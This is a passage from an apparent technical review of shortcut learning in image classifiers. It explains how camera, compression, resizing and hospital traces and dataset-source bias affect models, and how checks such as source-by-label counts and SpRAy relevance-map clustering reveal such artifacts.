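A high score on the check doesn't prove that a model uses the cue. Pandey gave Chameleon's generated images the same dimensions as its real ones, and made a control version with the same resizing and compression but the original proportions. Removing the size cue lowered detector performance by at most about 4 points, while the extra processing lowered it by 5 to 11. These detectors resize or crop every image to a fixed square, which hides most of the cue.

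A low score does not prove safety either. File headers would not have revealed the JPEG traces in the Firefly images, because those files were PNGs. They also would not have shown the blue bands around the aeroplanes, which appeared only after the software opened the files. To catch artifacts like these, a developer can repeat the check on the prepared images, for example by training a classifier on only their outer edges.

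## Traces left by cameras, scanners and image processing

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) found that a neural network had learned to use a flaw in camera lenses. They wanted the network to learn about objects from unlabelled photographs, so they cut two patches from the same ImageNet picture and trained it to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second one came from. Recognising a cat's ear and nose would help with this task. To block easier solutions, such as following a line from one patch into the next, they left a gap between the patches and shifted each one slightly at random.

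In some pictures, the network also used chromatic aberration as a shortcut. This effect occurs because a lens bends different colours of light by different amounts. In some cameras, it makes the green part of the picture slightly smaller than the red and blue parts, so edges away from the centre have green and magenta fringes. The fringes in a patch indicate where in the picture it came from. If the network can locate both patches, it can predict their relative position without recognising any object.

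To confirm that the fringes carry this information, the researchers trained a second network to predict the position of a single patch. On the 10% of pictures where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. They then removed each colour's green-magenta component. With a = (−1, 2, −1), the red, green and blue values c of a pixel become

c′ = c − [(a · c) / 6] · a

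Pure green (0, 1, 0) turns into the grey (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but most pictures look almost unchanged. The error rose to 0.321, which is better evidence than the comparison with guessing, because picking the best 10% of pictures biases that comparison in the network's favour. Replacing two of each patch's three colour channels with noise worked about as well. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) later proposed a gentler method that blurs the colours and keeps the brightness sharp.

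The second network shows that a patch's position can be decoded from the fringes, but not that the original network used them. Two other findings are evidence that it did. When Doersch and colleagues searched for patches that their early networks treated as similar, some matches came from the same position in other pictures, regardless of content. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) trained a component to edit shortcuts out of pictures, and for this task it mainly changed colour fringes at high-contrast edges.

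### How devices leave traces

Sensors add noise because light arrives unevenly and the electronics introduce small errors. A higher ISO setting amplifies the signal and the noise together, so pictures taken in dim light look grainier. Exposure time affects brightness and motion blur, and aperture affects how much of the scene is in focus.

Many cameras and websites also sharpen pictures automatically. A common method combines the original with a blurred copy:

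sharpened = α · original + (1 − α) · blurred

Sharpening with α = 2 doubles the difference between a pixel and its blurred value, so a pixel of brightness 0.6 with a blurred value of 0.5 becomes 0.7. Pixels on the bright side of an edge get brighter and those on the dark side get darker, which leaves a thin halo. Scanners differ in colour response, so two of them can record the same stained tissue in different shades of pink and purple.

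### What encoders retain about the camera

Ramos and colleagues tested 47 image encoders for traces of four processing steps and eight properties of the camera or its settings.

| Attribute | Type | Options | Accuracy by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | Processing | 6 | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | Processing | 3 | 33.3% |
| Amount of resizing | Processing | 3 | 33.3% |
| Resizing method | Processing | 4 | 25.0% |
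| Manufacturer | Acquisition | 9 | 11.1% |
| Camera model | Acquisition | 88 | 1.1% |
| Smartphone model | Acquisition | 12 | 8.3% |
| Smartphone or other camera | Acquisition | 2 | 50.0% |
| Exposure time | Acquisition | 16 | 6.3% |
| Aperture | Acquisition | 17 | 5.9% |
| ISO speed | Acquisition | 16 | 6.3% |
| Focal length | Acquisition | 13 | 7.7% |

They froze each encoder and trained only a linear probe, a simple classifier, on its output. If the probe predicts an attribute better than chance, the encoder's output contains information about that attribute.

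For the processing steps, the researchers altered pictures from ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. For the camera attributes, they collected 356,459 Flickr photographs whose files recorded the camera and its settings. The training and test photographs came from different photographers, so a probe could not succeed by recognising someone's style or favourite places.

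A probe could still predict the focal length from the subject, for example because people photograph birds with long lenses. The researchers therefore covered the central 95% of each photograph, leaving a thin rim. Encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet objects from such a rim, but the probes still predicted camera attributes well above chance. The probes did better on uncovered photographs, which suggests that the subject provides extra clues.

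Vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which learn from captions, generally retained the most information about image processing. Probes trained on the best ones exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet for JPEG compression, sharpening and the amount of resizing. Probes also did well on some networks trained with ImageNet labels, especially ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. Self-supervised encoders such as DINOv2, which learn without labels or captions, generally retained the least.

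The differences were smaller for cameras. With the centre covered, probes identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time with every vision-language encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some. No self-supervised encoder reached 30%, but this group had the best results on some other camera attributes.

### When a trace changes the answer

To test whether the traces affect decisions, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture according to the most similar training pictures. In one version of the test, only training pictures of the correct class had the same processing as the test picture, and in another, only those of the wrong classes did.

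Changes in image processing substantially affected accuracy for some encoders. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, though the choice of resizing method mostly made little difference. Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive to these changes, and self-supervised encoders were the least.

The test is deliberately extreme, since it requires a different training set for every test picture. Accuracy was typically only slightly lower than with uniform processing when the researchers assigned processing at random, or when all the training pictures differed from the test picture in the same way. The main danger is therefore a link between processing and class, which a standard robustness test that alters every test picture would not detect.

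To test the effect of the camera, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They gave each encoder one photograph as a query, and it had to find the other photograph of the same scene among photographs of other scenes. Every encoder did worse when the photographs of other scenes came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder's success rate fell from nearly perfect to below 85%.

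This is a more realistic test, because the traces came from real cameras and the correct match always showed the same scene from the same angle. But almost all the phones dated from 2018 or later and the other cameras from 2014 or earlier, so some pairs probably differ visibly in colour and sharpness. The result shows that camera type can affect a search, but it does not show that the traces responsible are invisible.

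### Why encoders learn these traces

Stojnić and colleagues argue that encoders learn traces because the traces help to predict labels and captions during training. They measured the association between JPEG settings and classes with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in the larger, 21,000-class version. Encoders trained on the larger version retained more information about processing and cameras, and this information interfered more with their classifications. However, the two versions also differ in size and content, so this comparison is only suggestive.

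The experiment in which researchers gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG settings is stronger evidence, because they controlled the link between settings and class. When JPEG settings were independent of class, probes could barely predict them from the trained network. As the link grew stronger, the network retained more information about JPEG settings, and also about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, so it had apparently learned to keep fine detail in general. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, information about processing increased in the early layers and then declined, but when the link was strong, it kept increasing in the later layers.

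To test this on web data, the researchers used about 40 million captioned images from the Re-LAION-2B collection whose files included camera details. Software grouped the captions into 6,238 topics. The researchers then selected three subsets of 6.4 million images each. One was a random sample, in which the V between topics and camera details was 0.255. For the stronger subset (V = 0.396), they kept only the 40 most common topics for each combination of camera details. For the weaker one (V = 0.166), they evened out the topics within each combination. (These values are not comparable with ImageNet's, because they concern different attributes and V depends on the number of categories.)

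They trained a ResNet-50 on each subset using CLIP's method. Camera and processing traces consistently affected classification and retrieval more in the encoder trained on the stronger subset, and tended to affect them less in the one trained on the weaker subset. Two other network designs gave similar results. The probes were less conclusive about how much information each encoder contained, so the experiment supports the claim about decisions better than the claim about decoding.

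Self-supervised encoders retain some traces even though they train without labels or captions, so a link with labels or captions cannot be the whole explanation. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that traces help these encoders match two altered versions of the same picture. The alterations, such as colour changes and blur, also destroy some of the traces, which may explain why self-supervised encoders are less sensitive to traces. When Ramos and colleagues added similar alterations to CLIP training, the encoder retained much less information about processing, though the effect on camera information was less consistent. However, SigLIP retains less information about JPEG settings than other vision-language encoders even without heavy alterations.

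### Two remedies

Stojnić and colleagues tried two remedies. The first randomly changes colours, blurs pictures and converts some to grey during training. The second adds a linear layer to a trained encoder. They trained this layer to stop a probe from predicting JPEG settings, while keeping the layer's output close to the encoder's original output.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. "Distraction" is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the test where only the correct class shares the test picture's processing and the test where only the wrong classes do. For cameras, it is the difference in retrieval success between when the other photographs come from the same type of camera and when they come from a different type.

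| Measure | No remedy | Altered training pictures | Added layer | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG settings decoded | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
| Resizing decoded | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Manufacturer decoded | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Distraction by JPEG | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
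| ImageNet accuracy | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The two remedies together nearly eliminated distraction by JPEG, but a probe could still decode the JPEG settings from the encoder's output more often than the 16.7% expected by chance. A trace can therefore remain in the output and have little effect on the encoder's decisions. The added layer was trained using only JPEG settings, but it also reduced distraction by resizing and cameras. In the watermark experiments of Li and colleagues, by contrast, suppressing one shortcut sometimes strengthened another.

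Altering the training pictures lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points but improved accuracy on unusual images, for example from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. The added layer also helped many widely used encoders on unusual images, but sometimes hurt those less sensitive to begin with, such as DINOv2. Removing traces can also be undesirable if the task is to detect AI-generated images, since the encoders more sensitive to JPEG settings did this noticeably better.

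### A factory inspection model that failed on better images

A model can be sensitive to image processing even if no trace is linked to a class. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied models that detect manufacturing defects after training only on pictures of intact products. (The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.) Their simplest model adds up the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between a new picture and the training pictures, and a large total indicates a defect.

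The researchers first shrank the pictures with a fast method that copies individual pixels and preserves grain. When they switched to a better method that smooths the result, the model missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

A made-up example shows how better images can cause more errors. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If grain makes each value differ by 0.05 from the nearest training picture, the squared differences add up to about 376. A scratch adds another 240, which brings the total to 616, above the alarm threshold of 500. If smoothing halves the differences due to grain, their sum of squares falls to 94 and the total to 334, so the model misses the scratch.

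Relevance maps that separated coarse from fine detail confirmed that the model relied heavily on fine detail, including in the background. Blurring every picture before it reached the model largely solved the problem, with F1 scores of 0.94 before the change of method and 0.93 after. Resetting the threshold for the new pictures might also have recovered some of the loss. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85, so the problem was not limited to simple models.

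The products and their defects stayed the same, so this is clear evidence that a processing trace can change a model's decisions. It is not an artifact shortcut in the strict sense, because the model had not learned to associate grain with defects.

Kauffmann and colleagues also found shortcuts based on text and logos in encoders trained without class labels. They built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. PubMedCLIP treated some X-rays as similar because they contained text. The classifier made no errors on images from NIH, but it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative images (40%) from the other source. With so few images, the exact rate is uncertain. For ordinary CLIP, adding a garbage truck logo to every picture reduced accuracy on eight kinds of truck from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the internal features that responded most to text restored it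 to 85.0%.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Pathologists examine thin slices of tissue stained purplish blue with hematoxylin and pink with eosin. Laboratories differ in how they preserve the tissue, how long they stain it and which scanner they use. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) investigated these differences in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of slides from many hospitals.

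Researchers trained networks to identify the hospital that had submitted each tissue slide. Across six types of cancer, the average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A network given only clinical facts about the patients averaged 0.623, so differences between patients probably explain little of this. Stain normalisation, which adjusts the colours of all slides towards a common standard, reduced the AUROC only modestly. The average AUROC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer type and method, even when the researchers converted the slides to grey.

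These results show that networks can identify the hospital, but not that a cancer model uses this information. To test whether one does, Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 medical, genetic and demographic features, splitting the data in two ways. The standard split assigns patients at random, so slides from one hospital can appear in both the training and test sets. The other split keeps all of a hospital's slides in the same part of the data, and an optimisation method assigns the hospitals so that each part has a similar share of patients with the feature.

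Keeping hospitals separate reduced the AUROC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 features that networks could predict with random splits, 20 were no longer significantly predictable.

| Feature | Cancer | Random split | Hospitals kept separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Squamous lung | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Survival for 3 years without progression | Squamous lung | 0.589 | 0.485 |
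| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| Mucinous (mucus-producing) type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Performance mostly held steady for features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as tumour grade. This suggests that the networks had relied on signs of the hospital mainly where the tissue gave little information. But staining and scanners may not explain every loss in performance. Patients differ between hospitals, some mutations are rare enough for chance to affect the results, and the method could not always balance the groups, particularly for colorectal cancer.

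Results from one hospital support the explanation based on hospital signatures. Most of the breast cancer patients from the University of Chicago had African ancestry, unlike those from the other hospitals. Networks trained with random splits wrongly assigned African ancestry to image tiles from Chicago patients with European ancestry more often than networks trained without that hospital's slides. However, only three of the 20 Chicago patients had European ancestry.

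Newer pathology encoders, pretrained on large collections of slides, also contain hospital signatures. De Jong and colleagues tested ten of them in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025). Their robustness index measures whether an encoder groups images more by biology (a value above 1) or by medical centre. Only one encoder exceeded 1, and only slightly. The study also found that when classifiers built on these encoders confused types of cancer, the errors were specifically attributable to images of other types from the same centre.

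*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve newer encoders with ordinary ResNets under eleven realistic changes to the images. The newer encoders were consistently more robust, though making them larger brought diminishing returns. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that shortcuts caused smaller losses in encoders that grouped images more by biology, but that no encoder was robust on every image.

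### Exposure and beam direction in chest X-rays

How easily a characteristic can be decoded from a representation may be a poor guide to how much it affects classification. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured both for 24 patient characteristics. They removed the part of an encoder's output that linearly predicted a characteristic, retrained a simple classifier for each of ten findings and measured the drop in AUROC. Probes could decode the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the AUROC for findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to decode, at 0.774, yet removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The study tested only patient characteristics, but the same method would work for acquisition settings. The method measures only linear use, and a more complex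 classifier could still decode sex after the removal.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) found that a chest X-ray classifier tended to give darker, apparently over-exposed images a higher probability of being abnormal. Experts suggested that portable machines were responsible, because their exposure varies more and hospitals often use them for inpatients. This is plausible but remains a hypothesis.

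*DDxBasis* (2026) tests more directly whether a classifier built on a frozen encoder relies on the direction of the X-ray beam. Suppose a disease is common in images taken from the front and rare in those taken from behind. The test first compares diseased patients imaged from the front with healthy patients imaged from behind, so direction helps the classifier. It then reverses the directions, so the same cue misleads the classifier. The AUROC differed by 0.225 between the two comparisons, far above the 0.05 threshold for reliance that the researchers had set in advance.

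The classifier's ranking therefore depends on the beam's direction or on something that accompanies it. Patients too ill to stand are usually X-rayed with the beam entering from the front, so they may look sicker even without the disease in question. Researchers cannot separate these explanations by changing the beam's direction in an existing X-ray.

The same study could edit a different acquisition trace, the black corners that appear when a film is rotated. The difference in AUROC for rotation was 0.046, just below the threshold. Filling in the corners reduced them from 4.6% of the image to 0.2% but barely changed the difference, which was then 0.051. The classifier was evidently not using the corners, so the difference must come from something else in those images.

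## What artifacts reveal about where a dataset came from

Many of the shortcuts described so far arose from where the pictures were collected. The tagged horses came from one horse-themed collection, the watermarked cartons probably came from suppliers' web pages, and most of the pneumonia cases came from one hospital. In each case, one source supplied far more of one class than of the others, and its pictures carried a mark. Other shortcuts had different origins, such as the padding around aeroplanes, which the researchers added themselves. But when a mark appears mainly in one class, the most likely explanation is the source of that class's pictures.

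Marks other than text can also reveal where a picture came from. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) cut a 20-by-20-pixel square from the top left corner of each picture in Yale Faces B, a face recognition dataset. A network trained on these corners, which show no face, identified the person far more often than chance. Perhaps each person sat for all their pictures in one session, so the network could recognize them by the background and lighting.

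### How PASCAL VOC got its horses

Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues explain in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* that the 2006 dataset included photographs taken specifically to show certain objects, which therefore tended to be large, well lit and central. For the 2007 dataset, the organisers tried to avoid this bias by using software to download 500,000 photographs from Flickr, so that no researcher's taste could influence the selection.

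The software searched by keyword, and its 22 terms for horses included "jump", "dressage", "trial" and "steeplechase", which probably explains why so many of the pictures show tournaments. It didn't limit the number of pictures from one photographer, so a professional tournament photographer who uploaded hundreds could easily supply a large share of the class.

The organisers noticed that the dataset contained too many Christmas trees, because Flickr listed recent photographs first and the software ran in January. For 2008, they added random dates to the searches. Limiting the number of pictures per photographer would have similarly fixed the problem with the tag.

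Annotators then considered 44,269 of the photographs and kept 9,963. They recorded each object's class, a box around it, the direction it faced, whether part of it was missing, and whether it was difficult to recognise (Everingham and Winn, 2007, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*). The annotations had no field for text or other marks on the photograph. One of the organisers checked every annotation, and users had reported only one error by the time the paper appeared, a viewpoint marked "unspecified" instead of "frontal".

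An annotator and an organiser had looked at every picture in this dataset, which is rare. The dataset has 561 pictures of horses, so roughly 110 carried the tag, or about one in 90 of all the annotated pictures. Anyone who saw a tag had no reason to report it, because the picture was correctly labelled as a horse.

More label checking would not have helped. According to Everingham, Eslami and colleagues in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, checking labels took up about half of the annotators' time by the later editions. The organisers did respond when someone pointed out a shortcut. In one task, entrants received a box around a person and had to name the action. Critics at the 2011 workshop objected that the shape of the box could help to distinguish walking and running from other actions, so in 2012 the organisers added a version that marked the person with a single point.

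The test set could not reveal the tag either, because the organisers had split one collection in half. Entrants who trained on outside data were not allowed to use Flickr pictures, and had to submit any they had collected so that the organisers could check for overlap with the test set. This protected against copies of test pictures, but not against the same photographers' pictures appearing in both halves of the official data.

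ImageNet's 14 million images came from search engines. A search for cardboard boxes returns pictures from companies that sell them, and anyone asked whether such a picture shows a carton would correctly say yes, even if text is printed across it.

### Name that dataset

If sources leave marks, a network should be able to identify which dataset a picture comes from. Torralba and Efros tested this in 2011 with "Name That Dataset". Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with much larger collections: YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC (captioned web images) and DataComp (captioned images from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). They trained on a million pictures from each. The table also includes two older results reported in *Name that manufacturer* (2020).

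| Who or what named the dataset | Choices | Accuracy | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier of 2011 | 12 image datasets | 39% | 8% |
| Classifier for brain scans | 4 MRI datasets | 66% | 25% |
| Network of 2024 | YFCC, CC, DataComp | 84.7% | 33.3% |
| Network of 2024 | 6 image datasets | 69.2% | 16.7% |
| 20 people | YFCC, CC, DataComp | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Network of 2024 | 3 random samples of YFCC | About 33% | 33.3% |

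The last row is a control in which all three "datasets" were random samples from the same collection. The network could memorise a small set of training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones, so the high scores elsewhere reflect real differences between the collections.

Liu and He also tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from six. Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of them and between 63% and 72% for the other four. Those four are exactly the combinations that contain both DataComp and LAION, which come from Common Crawl. Two datasets with a common source are harder to tell apart, as one would expect if the network is largely recognising the source.

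These results show that pictures contain information about which dataset they came from. This information becomes dangerous when the source also predicts the class that a model is supposed to recognise. The results don't show that any object classifier uses a harmful shortcut. The network was trained to name the dataset, so training rewarded it for finding any difference between datasets, including legitimate differences in subject matter.

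### Subject matter or image size?

Researchers disagree about what the networks use. Liu and He tried to rule out faint technical traces by degrading the training and test pictures. Accuracy was still 78.1% with strong blur, 75.1% with heavy noise and 78.4% at a resolution of 64 by 64 pixels. They concluded that the network must use more than such traces.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) reduced the images from the same three datasets to one kind of information at a time and trained a new model on each version.

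| What the model received | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Average colour of the picture | 48.5% |
| All the pixels, in random order | 52.2% |
| Boxes with the names of objects | 61.9% |
| A one-sentence caption written by another model | 63.8% |
| A paragraph-long caption | 66.1% |
| Outlines from an edge detector | 71.0% |
| A copy passed through an autoencoder | 77.4% |
| The original picture | 82.0% |

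The captions are the best evidence that the datasets differ in subject matter, because a sentence retains almost nothing of a picture's compression or size. Zeng and colleagues also infer from the autoencoder copies that technical traces matter less than content, but this inference is weaker. An autoencoder probably preserves a picture's overall sharpness, so an enlarged small image would still look soft in the copy.

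Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that image size explains most of the accuracy of networks trained to tell datasets apart. The datasets differ in their original image sizes, and resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on its original size. To test this, they gave three trained networks computer-generated textures with no recognizable content. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, where that size is common. They assigned between 493 and 571 of 1,000 textures measuring 640 by 640 to CC, where that size is more common.

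This shows that size can affect the answer when a picture contains no other evidence, but not how much it matters in an ordinary photograph. To test that, the researchers shrank every picture to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, which partly evens out the traces. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%, which was still twice as good as chance. Some of the drop may be due to the fine detail that shrinking removes.

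Saleknia and Sabokrou's most striking result is harder to interpret. They shrank each picture, enlarged it again and subtracted the original, then trained networks only on the difference. Accuracy rose to between 88% and 89%. They treat these difference images as pure resizing artifacts. But shrinking a picture removes its fine detail, including the edges of objects, and Zeng and colleagues had reached 71% with outlines alone.

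Finally, the researchers had software sort the pictures into three groups by their DINOv2 features, without dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets for only 47% of the pictures, which the researchers take as a sign that the subject matter hardly differs. That conclusion is too strong, because clustering finds the largest divisions in a collection, perhaps between people, landscapes and products. These need not coincide with the datasets, even if each dataset has a different mix. The captions, which came much closer to isolating subject matter, gave 64% to 66%.

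Both explanations are probably partly right. Subject matter alone identifies the dataset about twice as often as chance, and traces of the pictures' original sizes add to this. The size traces matter more for anyone combining datasets, because resizing every picture to the same dimensions does not hide where it came from.

### When each class has its own source

The worst case is a merged dataset in which all the positive examples come from one archive and all the negative ones from another. For example, a disease detector might be trained on 1,000 X-rays of patients with the disease, all from archive A, and 1,000 X-rays of healthy people, all from archive B.

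| | Archive A | Archive B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disease | 1,000 | 0 |
| Healthy | 0 | 1,000 |

A model that recognises which archive a picture came from will classify every picture in this dataset correctly, so testing on held-out pictures from the same dataset can't distinguish it from a model that recognises the disease. Reweighting the pictures won't help, because neither archive contains pictures both with and without the disease. Many COVID-19 detectors in 2020 were trained on data like this, which is why high scores on their own datasets meant so little.

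Even a few pictures in the empty cells are useful. If the team obtained 50 X-rays of healthy people from archive A and the model called most of them diseased, the team would know that something was wrong. If no such pictures exist, it may be better to leave a class out. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* dropped the class "fruit" from one collection because the backgrounds had been made white, which could have identified the class.

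Republishing makes the problem harder to see. If someone combines several archives and releases the result under a new name without recording each picture's source, a later team may merge it with one of the original archives. The same X-ray could then be in both the training and the test set. A test set that looks external may also share its source with the training data. For example, DataComp and LAION have different names and makers, but both come from Common Crawl.

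The VOC organisers used software that detects near-duplicate images even when their compression differs. The same kind of search would find copies across datasets, but not different pictures from the same photographer or scanner.

### Checking source against label

The most direct precaution is to record where each picture came from and which device took it, then count how often each source appears in each class. The VOC organisers had some of this information because their software saved Flickr's metadata with each photograph. According to a copy of the 2010 edition's description on Academic Torrents, they obscured each picture's source and owner during the competition and planned to name the contributor in the final release. Keeping sources secret during a contest doesn't prevent a check of how they are distributed across classes before or after it.

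Stojnić and colleagues summarised such counts with Cramér's V, a measure of association. Its formula is

V = √[χ² / (n · (k − 1))]

where n is the number of images and k is the number of sources or of classes, whichever is smaller. To get χ², one takes the difference between the actual count in each cell and the count expected if source and class were unrelated, squares it, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results.

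A low V can hide a serious problem in one class. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each. One photographer supplies 200 pictures of horses and nothing else, and 100 other sources supply the rest in equal shares. The photographer's mark would identify a horse with certainty, yet χ² is about 199,840, n is 1,000,000 and k is 101, so V is only 0.045. Chance variation alone would give about 0.03 in a table this large, so the calculation is worth repeating with shuffled labels. A list of the largest source in each class would show the problem more clearly, with a share of 20% for horses and 1% for every other class.

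Evening out the counts can help. When Stojnić and colleagues trained three encoders on captioned web images, the one trained on the evened-out subset was less affected by camera traces and was the best of the three at ordinary classification. However, each training set used less than a sixth of the available images.

Splitting the data by source, so that all of one photographer's or hospital's pictures are in either the training set or the test set, makes the test score more reliable, as it did in the pathology study that kept hospitals separate. For the horses, such a split would put every tagged picture in the same set, so the tag could no longer raise the score. But the method works only if each class has several sources. If every positive example comes from one hospital, either the training set or the test set will have no positive examples.

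Developers should also keep the original files. Resizing and resaving a collection gives every file the same dimensions and format, so a table of file properties shows no sign of a shortcut even though traces of the original sizes remain in the pixels.

Documentation is useful for similar reasons. The VOC organisers published their search terms and the order in which Flickr returned results, so readers can still work out why the horse class contains so many tournaments. They could not have done this from the number of images per class alone.

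All these checks depend on choosing the right kind of source. Every picture in VOC 2007 came from Flickr, so a table of classes by website would have shown nothing unusual, but a table of classes by photographer probably would have shown a pattern. The same problem can arise within a single hospital, where two departments may use different scanners.

Camera details are often missing from web images. Only about 2% of the roughly two billion images in Re-LAION-2B still have them, and those images may not be typical, because whether the details survive depends partly on which website published the image. The web address can serve as a rough substitute, but a large shop or photo-sharing site hosts pictures from thousands of people, and copies of one person's pictures may be spread over many sites.

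## Finding unknown artifacts by sorting relevance maps

A table of sources can expose an artifact only if someone has recorded the right kind of source. Even without that record, an artifact that the trained model relies on should show up in its relevance maps. But each map covers one image, and ImageNet has more than a million. Reading even a sample of the maps is slow, and people can miss what they don't expect, as the researchers did with the padding around aeroplanes.

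Other tests cover a whole dataset but can only check for a property that someone has already named. The best known use a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction in a network's internal representation that separates images with a property from images without it. These tests can measure how strongly a network responds to stripes or to a watermark, but someone first has to collect example images of the property, and nobody would have thought to do that for blue padding.

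Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in 2019. It automatically sorts relevance maps into groups, so a person needs to look at only a few examples from each.

### How SpRAy sorts the maps

SpRAy handles one class at a time. It computes an LRP map for every picture in the class, divides each map into a 20-by-20 grid and adds up the relevance in each cell. This turns each picture into a list of 400 numbers, whatever its original size. Grids with 5, 10 or 50 cells per side gave much the same results.

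The software then links each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps, or about six for a class of 300 pictures. A matrix W records these links, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. A second matrix, D, has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The difference between them is called the graph Laplacian:

L = D − W

Its eigenvalues show how many groups the maps form. To see why, let v be any list with one number per map. Then

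vᵀLv = Σ (v_i − v_j)², summed over all linked pairs

This sum is zero whenever linked maps have equal numbers. If the maps fall into groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number and the sum is still zero, so L has one eigenvalue of exactly zero per group.

Real groups usually have a few stray links between them, which raise some of the zeros slightly. For example, six maps in two groups of three, with every map linked to the others in its group, have eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Adding one link between the groups changes them to 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The two small values before the large jump, called an eigengap, still indicate two groups.

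For the VOC classes, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group, and a person inspects the groups.

### Four ways to recognise a horse

For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. In one group, the relevance was on the horse and rider. In another, it was on hurdles and other features of show jumping. In the other two, relevance was high on the copyright tag, with portrait photographs in one group and landscape photographs in the other. This split probably comes from fitting all the maps to the same square grid, which changes the tag's shape and position differently in the two formats.

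Lapuschkin and colleagues also sorted the photographs themselves, but this did not reveal the tag. The eigenvalues indicated a single group, arranged by colour and composition. The tag covers too few pixels to make two photographs similar, but it can dominate their relevance maps. The deep network's relevance maps for horses also formed a single group.

The eigenvalues can also suggest which classes to inspect first. A small second eigenvalue means the maps nearly separate into two groups. By this measure, "horse" ranked first of the 20 classes for the Fisher vector classifier and only sixth for the deep network. "Aeroplane" ranked third for the deep network and had unusually large gaps between its smallest eigenvalues, which led the researchers to the padding.

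Only the grouping is automatic in SpRAy, although Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the method provides this summary "without any human interaction". People had to recognise what the pictures in each group had in common and decide whether it was a legitimate sign of a horse. The eigenvalues also gave little sign that the Fisher vector classifier used plain background in the upper left of a picture as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers noticed this bias only when they plotted the maps in two dimensions.

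Another weakness of SpRAy is that it compares maps cell by cell, so it works best when an artifact stays in one place. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) points out that SpRAy may miss artifacts whose shape or position varies. If a watermark were placed at random, the relevance would fall in different cells in each map, and the affected pictures might never form a group.

### Ranking a thousand classes

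Comparing eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes but hardly for ImageNet's 1,000, so Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to give each class a single score. They used the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector contains one number per map, and a map's numbers across these eigenvectors are its coordinates in a new space, the spectral embedding. Maps with many links between them lie close together there, which makes groups easier to separate and plot.

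The researchers clustered the maps in this space in several ways and used Fisher discriminant analysis to measure how well the clusters separated. In one dimension, the separability R of a clustering is

R = Σ (cluster mean − overall mean)² / Σ (map − its cluster mean)²

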